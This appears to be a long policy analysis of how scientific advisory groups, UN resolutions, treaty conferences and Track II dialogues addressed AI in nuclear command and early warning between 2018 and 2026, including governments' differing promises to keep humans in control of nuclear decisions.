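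The group began work in February 2023. Its experts come from governments, universities, international organisations and civil society, and serve as individuals. The selection aimed for gender and regional balance. Lewis and Mian give nuclear engineering, verification, meteorology, public health and environmental science as examples of the expertise the treaty's members wanted, but don't mention computing. These examples suggest where the treaty's members thought the scientific questions lay, though the group may still include people who know about AI. In 2024 the group started a pilot network of outside scientists, which had 24 members by the following autumn.

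### A new study of nuclear war

In October 2023 the SAG gave the treaty's second meeting a survey of nuclear arsenals, their risks and their effects. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA) later published an illustrated edition, *Report of the Scientific Advisory Group* (2023). The SAG recommended, among other things, that members ask the UN General Assembly for an independent study of what would happen in the weeks to decades after a nuclear war. The Assembly had last requested such a study in 1985 and received it in 1988.

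The SAG wanted the new study to cover supply chains, health care, food and energy as well as climate and fallout, and to examine whether damage to one could cause damage to the others. For instance, a failed harvest in one region might stop exports that another region relies on. Even the United States seems to know little about such effects. In 2023 and 2024 the US National Academies reported to Congress on how American officials model nuclear war. The Pentagon's models estimate blast, cratering and some of the immediate casualties, but not the economic, social or political consequences.

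In autumn 2024 Ireland and New Zealand, which both belong to the TPNW, introduced what became General Assembly resolution 79/238, calling for a panel of 21 scientists appointed by the Secretary-General. The 48 sponsors included Norway and Switzerland, which have not joined the treaty. Only France, Russia and Britain voted against it. The panel was formed in July 2025 and will report in 2027. In April 2026 governments and scientific experts met at UN headquarters to discuss its work, according to Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026).

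This is the clearest success of any scientists' group in the period. The SAG recommended the study about a year before the resolution, in a report the treaty's members had requested, and some of those members then took the proposal to the Assembly. The subjects in the resolution closely match the SAG's list. Lewis and Mian say that people had been proposing a new UN study for about a decade, so the group didn't invent the idea. But the proposal went nowhere for most of that decade, then succeeded within about a year of reaching governments through an official body, which is evidence that the group mattered.

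Other events could also explain the timing. Russia's war in Ukraine had made nuclear war seem less remote, and in April 2024 the science academies of the G7 countries issued their first joint statement on nuclear weapons. These events probably made it easier to win votes, but they explain less well why the Assembly chose this particular study. The panel has yet to report, though, and its findings may not change policy, since a government can know how bad a nuclear war would be and still plan for one.

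### What the advisers wrote about AI and sensors

The Scientific Advisory Group (2025) gave AI one paragraph in the risk section of its update for the treaty's third meeting, in March 2025. The group noted that the presidents of China and the United States had agreed in November 2024 to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, and said this development "could prevent some new nuclear risks". It did not explain what those risks are or ask the treaty's members to act on them.

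The section also repeats a general point from 2023, that new technologies influence risk, as do wars, leaders, military doctrines and changing populations. The Scientific Advisory Group's *Key Findings and Recommendations* (2025), a summary of the update, also includes this point.

The SAG devoted four paragraphs to military exercises, warning that a rival might mistake preparations for a nuclear exercise for preparations for an attack. It suggested research into this danger, more advance notice of exercises, possible limits on them, and a halt to exercises in regions where nuclear-armed states are in a crisis. These proposals have some bearing on AI, because software that looks for signs of an attack would have the same trouble as an officer in telling the two kinds of preparation apart, and advance notice would help both.

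The update's section on nuclear testing deals with sensors that measure fallout, which matter more to countries like Kazakhstan and Kiribati than satellites that track missile trucks. Kazakhstan will need fixed instruments to record radiation in real time at Semipalatinsk, the test site around which American seismologists set up their stations in 1986. Kiribati, where Britain and the United States set off 33 nuclear explosions, is worse off. Its last environmental survey was more than 20 years ago, and Britain has concluded that no further cleanup is necessary but has not released much of the data.

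A shortage of evidence may also explain the brief treatment of AI. The SAG wrote that there was too little data for a meaningful estimate of the risk that someone will use nuclear weapons in a conflict. Scientists can sample soil and model smoke, but secrecy hides most of what they would need to know about warning software. It is reasonable for advisers to concentrate on subjects they can measure, but as a result the update's risk section gave little help to members who wanted to act on AI later that year.

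### Mexico's resolution on AI

In autumn 2025 Mexico proposed the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), is known as Resolution 80/23. It has four operative paragraphs:

1. The Assembly demands human control and oversight of NC3 systems, with or without AI, until countries eliminate nuclear weapons.
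2. It urges nuclear-weapon states that have not done so to publish policies confirming that these systems will remain under human control and will not start a decision to use nuclear weapons by themselves. States should also tell other governments how they carry this out, voluntarily and without harming their national security.
3. It stresses the need for common understandings and confidence-building measures, which governments should develop in the forums they already have.
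4. It puts the subject on the Assembly's agenda again for autumn 2026.

The preamble describes the problem well. It warns that AI could distort the information leaders rely on and shorten the time they have to respond, and it mentions automation bias and "hallucinations", the false statements that language models produce. It also notes that AI might help verify disarmament. But the operative paragraphs call for "human control and oversight" without saying what these involve. They include none of the conditions for meaningful control that participants in Pugwash's consultation in Rome listed the next July.

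The second paragraph has another gap because it refers to "nuclear-weapon states". In UN documents, that term usually means the five states the NPT recognizes as such, so India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan could say that the Assembly had not asked them to publish anything.

The United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) records several governments' later accounts of the negotiations. Egypt voted for the draft but regretted that Mexico had given up much of its original ambition on disarmament and risk reduction while seeking agreement, and that the nuclear-weapon states "still elected to turn their back". The Egyptian delegate also objected to the word "possible" in the draft's title, because Egypt regards the risks as real, and asked for an urgent discussion based on scientific evidence.

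Switzerland said that the changes had improved the text and helped to win its vote, but it still found the resolution too vague about human control of nuclear weapons in particular and about what should happen next. It abstained on the preamble's paragraph about technical flaws, which lists malfunction and intrusion among the limitations of AI. The Swiss delegate pointed out that any computer can break down or be hacked. A cheap chip, not AI, caused the American false alarms of June 1980. The Swiss criticism of the drafting is fair, though it doesn't weaken the case for human control. Japan praised Mexico's efforts but abstained on the whole resolution, saying that it had to balance AI's risks against its opportunities.

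### Who voted against, and why

The First Committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025). On 1 December the full Assembly adopted it by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States. Of the world's nine nuclear-armed states, only China, India and Pakistan did not vote against it.

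The Assembly voted on related subjects the same day, and the results help explain the opposition. The figures below come from the United Nations and from *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a record kept by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will.

| Subject of the resolution | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command (80/23) | 118 | 9 | 44 |
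| Military AI in general | 167 | 5 | 5 |
| Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| Support for the TPNW | 119 | 45 | 12 |
| "Reducing nuclear danger" | 117 | 50 | 11 |

Mexico's resolution on AI and nuclear weapons, 80/23, had about as many supporters as the other two nuclear resolutions but far fewer opponents. Japan, for example, voted against the resolution supporting the TPNW but abstained on 80/23. Other American allies probably did the same, which would account for many of the 44 abstentions.

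Britain and France did not oppose or abstain on the general resolution on military AI, so their objection to 80/23 was probably to its demands on nuclear policy. Both countries already promise to keep people in control, and the preamble quotes that promise. But a government can make such a promise voluntarily and still object when the Assembly demands it, especially if other countries might then ask how it keeps its word. The two-page text also uses the phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" four times. The phrase reassures abolitionists that safeguards will not replace disarmament, but it is awkward for a government that intends to keep its weapons.

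The United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea opposed both AI resolutions. Klare quotes the American objection to the general one, that it risked "creating a global governance regime" to put AI under central control. The United States had supported a similar resolution in 2024, under President Biden, so the change owed more to the election than to the technology. Klare plausibly attributes the vote on nuclear command to the same outlook, but the American delegate also had another complaint about the nuclear resolutions as a group. The delegate told the committee that disarmament was held up by China's and Russia's refusal to negotiate seriously, not by "a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements."

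Scientists' influence on Resolution 80/23 is hard to establish. Researchers had raised the subject years earlier, for example at RAND's workshops in 2017. But governments had also acted before Mexico did. Britain, France and the United States promised human control in 2022, and China and the United States agreed on it in 2024. The resolution refers to government statements and earlier UN documents, and cites no scientific study. Some of its terms, such as "automation bias", come from research, so somebody in the negotiations had probably read some of it or talked to people who had. The terms are too general to trace to a particular person or network.

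The political explanation is also strong. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, describe how AI appeared on agendas across the UN and beyond in 2025. The Secretary-General published his first report on military AI that year, and in September he told the Security Council that humanity's fate could not be left to an algorithm. Mexico has promoted nuclear disarmament since the 1960s and could have drafted such a resolution without advice from Pugwash or similar groups. On the available evidence, scientists helped make the subject familiar and diplomats did the remaining work.

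In a separate proposal, Brazil and Norway asked the committee to set up a group of scientific and technical experts on how to verify nuclear disarmament, an idea similar to the seismologists' group that governments created in Geneva in 1976. The United States said it shared the aim but voted against the proposal because of the cost. Egypt voted in favour but warned that nuclear-armed states could use long discussions about verification as an excuse to delay disarmament.

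The general resolution on military AI scheduled three days of informal talks in Geneva in 2026. The UN's disarmament office was to summarise them for the General Assembly's autumn session. Resolution 80/23 also put the nuclear question back on that session's agenda.

### The NPT conference of 2026

The NPT review conference of April and May 2026 was a better place to reach the main nuclear powers, because all five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises attend. Several groups tried to use it. In February the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) held a briefing, *The nuclear–AI nexus* (2026), on what AI might mean for the treaty's three subjects: disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful nuclear energy. Switzerland sponsored the briefing series. Pugwash's collection of essays for the conference included one by Haneen Khalid on scientific influence and emerging nuclear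 risk, which emphasised transparency.

On 5 May, in the conference's second week, Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security (2026) presented its research on the race to develop new military technologies, including AI, missile defence and sensors that continuously monitor the whole Earth. The presentation brought the scientists' two concerns, about hidden weapons and about trusted warning, to the negotiating diplomats.

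None of it affected the outcome. Perera's *TPNW First Review Conference 2026* (2026) reports that the conference ended in May without an agreement. Arms Control Today's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) adds that the conference failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons, despite growing debate about it.

The votes of the previous December suggest one reason. Four of the five recognised nuclear powers voted against Resolution 80/23, and language modelled on it would have needed their consent, because NPT review conferences work by consensus. A single government can block a text, as Russia did in 2022. The four might have accepted a milder sentence, perhaps one that only noted promises they had already made. But any sentence on AI would have failed anyway, because the conference did not adopt the document. *Nuclear Nonproliferation Outcomes Stall in Backdrop of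 Geopolitical Strife* (Hossain, 2026) connects the year's stalled diplomacy with wider conflicts between states, which no paper on warning software could have resolved.

Scientists had proposals ready before the conference and channels to the delegates, but governments adopted no wording to compare with the proposals. The choice of channel may also have limited what the scientists could achieve. Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand, which all belong to the TPNW, cosponsored the Princeton event. Ireland and New Zealand had introduced the resolution on the effects of nuclear war, and Mexico the one on AI. These governments are valuable allies in the General Assembly, where a majority is enough. At an NPT conference, scientists also need to persuade the governments most likely to object, and those governments were not sponsoring their events.

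### The TPNW's first review conference

The TPNW's members agreed more easily because no nuclear-armed state attended. Xolisa Mabhongo, a South African ambassador, presided over their first review conference from 30 November to 4 December 2026. According to the Associated Press story in the Daily Sitka Sentinel, the treaty has 75 full members, 26 countries that have signed but not ratified it, and 46 observers. These total 147, compared with the UN's 193 member states, though a few of the 147 are not UN members. About 1,000 people from non-governmental organisations registered and held more than 80 side events, some on AI, according to an ICAN message reprinted in nuclear-news' *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review* (2026).

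The final declaration warns about AI and other new technologies in "nuclear command, control, communication and early warning systems". Its mention of early warning goes further than Resolution 80/23, which does not include the term. A government that regards its radars and satellites as separate from its command system could claim the resolution does not cover them.

The declaration calls on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. The laureates who met in Rome in July had asked for more, a treaty against the reckless integration of AI into nuclear systems.

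Those states can also easily ignore the call because it appears in a declaration in which TPNW members pledge to "challenge the dangerous fallacy of nuclear deterrence". A British official might agree with every word about AI and still be unable to endorse a document that describes British defence policy this way. Abolitionists would answer that the treaty exists to reject deterrence and that a declaration without the pledge would be dishonest. Both points are reasonable, and together they suggest that the TPNW is a better forum for stating norms than for negotiating safeguards.

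The AI passage is no easier to trace to a scientist than Resolution 80/23 was. Scientists and campaigners had raised concerns about warning systems for decades, and some were at the conference. But the Assembly had adopted its own demand for human control a year earlier, and members could have built on that. Mexico provides a direct link between the two texts. Karim reports that Braulio Fausto, a disarmament adviser at Mexico's mission to the UN, spoke about AI in nuclear systems at the campaigners' forum held before the conference, so ideas were also passing from diplomats to activists.

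The SAG's mandate was also up for renewal at the conference. Perera reports that members made the group permanent, in one of nine decisions adopted by consensus. Perera's account is on a personal website, and neither the Associated Press story nor ICAN's message mentions the decision, so it needs confirmation from the conference's own documents. IPPNW asked for a renewal in a speech on 3 December, the day before the conference closed, but the speech is unlikely to have caused a decision that delegations must already have been negotiating. The group's record, above all the UN study of nuclear war, is a better explanation. If the group is permanent, it can follow a subject such as warning software for years without having to justify its existence at the next conference.

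Members also agreed on a UN-managed programme to match communities harmed by nuclear tests with offers of help. They postponed a trust fund for victims and for cleaning up contaminated land. Indonesia will chair their next meeting, in late 2028, according to Perera.

Melissa Parke, the head of ICAN, argued that the conference had influenced the nuclear powers even though they stayed away. The week before it opened, Britain had begun an inquiry into the treatment of veterans of its nuclear tests. During the conference, France widened its law on compensation for people harmed by French tests. Parke said both governments knew the issue was important to the conference.

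The timing is suggestive, but it is the only evidence Parke offered. The French National Assembly passed its reform on 1 December, the conference's second day, so the law was probably drafted before the conference began. Test veterans and their families have campaigned for years in both countries, and their pressure would explain the measures at least as well. The conference may have affected when the two governments acted more than whether they did. Both measures deal with explosions from decades ago, and a government can pay for those without changing the forces it has on alert today.

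## National policy and talks between rivals, 2018 to 2026

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had accepted the principle of human control in their own statements before the ban treaty's conference called for it. Those statements differ in wording, which affects how far each government could let AI warn and advise its leaders without breaking its commitment.

### What each government has promised

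In its defence AI strategy of June 2022, Britain promised to maintain "human political control of our nuclear weapons" whatever AI it used in its strategic systems. That August Britain, France and the United States promised in a joint paper to the NPT review conference to keep human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. In its Nuclear Posture Review that October, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for the same actions, whether the president was deciding to start or to end nuclear use. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects these texts and most of the later ones.

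Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later described this in China-US Focus as their first substantive joint statement on the security risks of AI. China added in a November 2025 white paper that all relevant weapons systems must be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions".

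In October 2025 Su and colleagues found no clear official position from Russia, India, Israel or North Korea. Russia and India have since made statements, but Israel and North Korea are still missing from the Arms Control Association's list.

| Government | Promise | Does it cover warning and advice? | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A human in the loop for informing and carrying out the president's decisions (2022, repeated in 2026) | Yes, in general terms | Policy; a 2024 law covers only carrying out the decision |
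| Britain and France | Human control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions (2022) | Yes, in general terms | Policy |
| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024) | No | Statement with the United States |
| Russia | Human judgement plays "a decisive role" in the nuclear field (2026) | Unclear | Report to the NPT conference |
| India | Nuclear decisions "will remain under human control" (2026) | No | Speech to the Conference on Disarmament |
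| Pakistan | Supports meaningful human control over decisions on nuclear use | Only in a document that it endorsed | Comment to the UN |

The document that Pakistan endorsed came from a September 2024 conference on military AI in Seoul. It repeats the American, British and French wording almost exactly, so on paper Pakistan has accepted a broader principle than China has.

No treaty contains any of these promises, but a public promise can still bind a government. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself by announcing that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. France had named a definite act and shown that it meant to keep its word. Most of the promises about human control describe a policy or affirm a "need", so a court would have little to enforce. Other countries could also detect a test in the atmosphere, but they cannot see how a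 rival's warning software works.

### What the promises leave open

Suppose a satellite detects heat over an enemy's missile field. One program classifies it as a launch, another combines it with radar data and predicts the target, and a third drafts a summary with three possible responses. An officer reads the summary to the president, who chooses a response, and missile crews carry out the order. This would be consistent with the Biden–Xi statement because a person made the decision. It might also satisfy the American promise if the officer counts as the human in the loop for "informing" the president.

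The three Western governments have not said which actions are "critical", or what the person involved must be able to do. Under the usual definition, which the Pentagon has used since 2012, a human is "in the loop" when a weapon needs a person to select and authorise each target, and "on the loop" when a person can only step in to stop it. Neither description fits a warning satellite well, because it does not attack targets. Su and colleagues add that governments may mean either arrangement when they say "human control".

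The American wording has also changed. The 2022 text required a human for all the critical actions, while the Trump administration, in its report to the 2026 NPT conference, promised a human "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions. The new wording omits the explicit requirement for a person in each critical action, although it sounds stricter. This may be a change in drafting rather than policy.

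In a comment to the UN in December 2024, Russia opposed using terms such as "meaningful human control" and "explainability" in international agreements because international law does not define them clearly. This is a fair legal point, but a government that wanted no outside limits on its software would also make it. Russia called human control an important constraint on weapons with AI and said there were several ways to exercise it.

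India has published more than most countries about how it would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Only a political council can authorise their use, and an executive council provides it with information. India's promise clearly covers the political council's decision but does not address what software the executive council may rely on.

American commanders already use AI to inform themselves. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which controls the country's nuclear forces, said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission and helped it interpret vast streams of data, according to Kimball. This does not break the American promise, provided people check the results, but outsiders cannot know how those people check the results or how often they reject them.

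In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no active discussions between the main nuclear-armed states on how to put human control into practice. Its *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) proposes technical talks between them on "firebreaks", automatic barriers that would stop AI actions from leading to nuclear escalation. Such talks would at least require each government to say where in its own system a barrier should go.

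### The American law

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired it, and many of its members came from technology companies or defence. In 2021 the commission urged Washington to talk to Russia and China about how AI affects stability in a crisis, and recommended that the main powers declare that only a person may authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The recommended declaration is the clearest case of experts proposing the American policy before officials announced it. But Congress had appointed these experts to help the United States compete in AI, and they did not speak for the disarmament networks.

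In April 2023 Senator Edward Markey and three members of the House, Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck, introduced a bill to turn the principle into law. It would have barred the government from spending money on an autonomous weapons system that launched a nuclear weapon, or chose targets for one, without meaningful human control. Congress did not pass it. The ban would have had real force, because an official who ignored it would have broken the law, but it would not have covered warning software.

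Congress chose a milder provision the next year. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, which Biden signed in December 2024, makes it American policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. The provision stays in force when the president changes, since only Congress can repeal it. But "should" is weak, and the provision covers only what happens after the president has decided. In this respect it is narrower than the administration's own policy, which also covers the information on which the president decides.

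Campaigners wanted Congress and the White House to act. The Arms Control Association runs a public appeal to keep a human in the loop, and in November 2024 it published *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*, which urged the incoming administration to deal with decision-support software and autonomous weapons as well. These proposals go well beyond section 1638, and the paper appeared only six weeks before Biden signed the act, so it is poor evidence that the association influenced the text.

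The phrase "positive human actions" more likely comes from the military's own practice. From the late 1950s, Strategic Air Command sent its bombers out under "positive control", which required crews to turn back unless they received a further order to attack. Decades before anyone in Congress worried about machine learning, American officers were therefore familiar with the principle that a failure to receive a message must never start a war.

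### Talks among the five powers

Official contact among the five NPT nuclear powers had largely broken down by the spring of 2022, but their experts kept meeting. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a Swiss foundation that trains diplomats and officers, and the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, ran a series of talks called the Normandy P5 Initiative. The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025) lists four in-person meetings between January 2022 and December 2024, and several online. The institute and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation paid for most of the work.

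The organisers invited people from all five countries who did not represent their governments, wrote up the discussions themselves, and consulted the five countries' disarmament ambassadors separately. A Russian and an American could therefore explore an idea without committing either government to it, and the organisers could tell officials what they had heard.

The group held one session on AI and nuclear command in December 2023, found it useful, and devoted the following year to the subject. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *P5 Experts Roundtable* (2024) summarises an online meeting in June 2024. The experts thought that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear systems would be difficult, and that governments avoided the subject because of secrecy, competition, a belief that the technology was immature, and denial that it posed any risk. But they thought a joint declaration on human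 responsibility "ought to be achievable", because the five governments had already made such statements separately or in a smaller group.

That gave China and Russia too much credit. A month earlier, the State Department's Paul Dean had publicly asked both countries to match the Western promise, according to TechSpot's *US seeks assurance from China and Russia*. His request implies that they had not yet done so.

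The final meeting took place in Geneva in early December 2024, and the Future of Life Institute and the Strategic Foresight Group published their framework the following February. Its proposals go well beyond a promise to keep humans in control:

- Leaders should have a second source of information whenever a program that works with probabilities supplies a warning or advice.
- Engineers should keep the launch system physically separate from warning and advisory software, so that no program could send a launch order by itself.
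- Backup programs should learn from different data, which would make them less likely to repeat each other's mistakes.
- Governments should not attack each other's nuclear command systems through computer networks or feed them false data.
- Senior military leaders from the five countries should meet every two years to discuss AI and nuclear weapons.

The separation is useful protection against a faulty program or a hacker, but a frightened officer can still carry a false warning from one system to the other. The second source of information addresses that danger better. The framework also says it may be "utopian" to demand transparency about such secret algorithms, and suggests starting with software that a country's own operators can understand.

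The Future of Life Institute paid for the talks and then helped write the recommendations. Neither document records which recommendations the Chinese and Russian participants supported. The five governments have not issued the joint declaration recommended in both documents.

### The Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue

A separate series of talks involves only Americans and Chinese. The Brookings Institution, a Washington policy institute, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy began the talks in October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026. *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024) reports that the two teams met quietly in neutral countries, with money from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation. Fu Ying, who founded the Tsinghua centre, is a former vice foreign minister, and two of the American participants, Ryan Hass and David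 Edelman, have worked in government.

In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Edelman says that officials rarely have time for a hundred hours of discussion or a fifty-page study. Outsiders in such talks can do that work, and governments keep "total deniability" if they dislike the result. Edelman suggests that these experts may bring better ideas than diplomats, but does not claim that they have better access. Hass says that progress is uneven and some meetings achieve nothing.

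Much of the work has been on definitions. The two teams published a glossary of AI terms in August 2024, and Dong Ting, a Tsinghua participant, told China Daily that the aim was both to agree on definitions and to understand "why we define things differently." This is useful because Beijing and Washington define nuclear command, control and communications differently and could sign the same text while committing to different things.

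Members of both delegations have also written jointly about military AI in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, introduced by Sisson. The Chinese side set out its own ideas in June 2026 in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). In it, Sun Chenghao suggests that China and the United States ask Britain, France and Russia to join their 2024 statement, take it to the UN, and consider extending it to other powerful strategic weapons. He also wants experts to divide nuclear operations into steps and identify the risk at each one, which would help settle what human control means for warning and advice.

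Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command "unrealistic" and thinks some uses may be beneficial, so his proposal conflicts with the physicians' demand for no integration at all. He also advises the governments to build on the principle they share before attempting substantive military talks.

By September the atmosphere had worsened. An article from Tsinghua CISS reported that American officials suspected Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American models, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had raised the possibility of sanctions. It warned that distrust was spreading into AI security, where the experts had hoped to make progress.

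### Did the talks prepare the 2024 statement?

The case for the Brookings dialogue is plausible. When Biden and Xi met, its members had been discussing AI and security for five years, knew officials, and had published their glossary three months earlier. Sun writes that unofficial talks can build a consensus that eventually supports official ones.

The Geneva talks have a weaker claim because the experts there were trying to extend a government policy that they had not originated. They took up AI more than a year after the three Western governments had made their promise, and the June 2024 summary relied on existing government statements as grounds for hope. The framework came out three months after the Lima meeting.

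Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments would discuss AI. Dean made his public request in May 2024. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a meeting in Geneva that same month between officials from the White House and the State Department and a Chinese Foreign Ministry delegation. The meeting may not have helped much, since Hass calls it "shambolic" and says that the two sides arrived with different expectations. But it shows that the American government was pursuing the subject directly and did not need an academic to raise it.

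Saltini and Pan (2024) note in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that the Lima statement echoes the Western paper of 2022. Both refer to maintaining human control. The main difference is that the later text omits "informing and executing", which would have touched on warning and advice. These problems worried the experts in Geneva most, so if specialists helped to prepare the statement, they did not get their main concern into it.

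Existing military doctrine explains why the United States could agree so easily, but it explains less about China, which had not made this promise before. Leaders may also have agreed because they dislike sharing authority with generals or machines. Several national statements fit this explanation. Britain promises "political" control, Russia stresses oversight by its highest leaders, and China wants to prevent "unauthorized actions". Leaders could want all of this without knowing the research on automation bias.

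The promise also did not require either country to remove a program, admit an inspector or disclose anything, and neither was publicly planning to let AI decide on a launch. Such limited demands make agreement easier, but they do not explain why the two governments waited until November 2024. They may have agreed then because it was Biden's last meeting as president with Xi, and both men had reason to want a result.

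Together, these explanations account for the statement fairly well without the unofficial talks. The Brookings dialogue may have helped by making the subject familiar to Chinese specialists before their government had to take a position, but there is no record like that of Velikhov taking the seismologists' plan to the Soviet government for approval. Deniability makes such evidence hard to obtain, which would hide any real influence and also makes exaggerated claims hard to disprove.

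### Trump and Xi

Official talks on AI lapsed after Biden left office. China raised the subject when Donald Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but nothing followed, according to CNAS (2026). CNAS, a Washington policy institute, urged Trump to reaffirm the nuclear promise. In May 2026 the two presidents agreed in Beijing to start a new government dialogue. At the White House that September, they agreed to exchange views again by November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

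*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) describes these steps as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary and meant to reduce misunderstanding. They include no means of enforcement or verification. In its account of the September meeting, China said that "AI must be kept under human control". That is broader than the 2024 statement but vaguer, because it does not mention nuclear weapons.

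The case for crediting the unofficial talks with the incident channel is somewhat stronger. Before Trump's visit to Beijing, Xiao Qian, the deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, wrote an essay recommending stronger communication about major AI incidents. Xiao argued that in a crisis one country might mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. The governments agreed to a channel a few months after the essay. But Washington and Moscow have had a hotline since 1963, and American officials could easily have thought of an AI version themselves.

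Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told an American broadcaster that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen, but the full text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) does not mention AI. Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times.

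Bessent described the understanding between Trump and Xi once as requiring human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and once as requiring it only in "major" military operations. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles would break the first rule but probably not the second. Both rules would cover a nuclear launch, but a program that warns a president of incoming missiles might not be covered by either. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.
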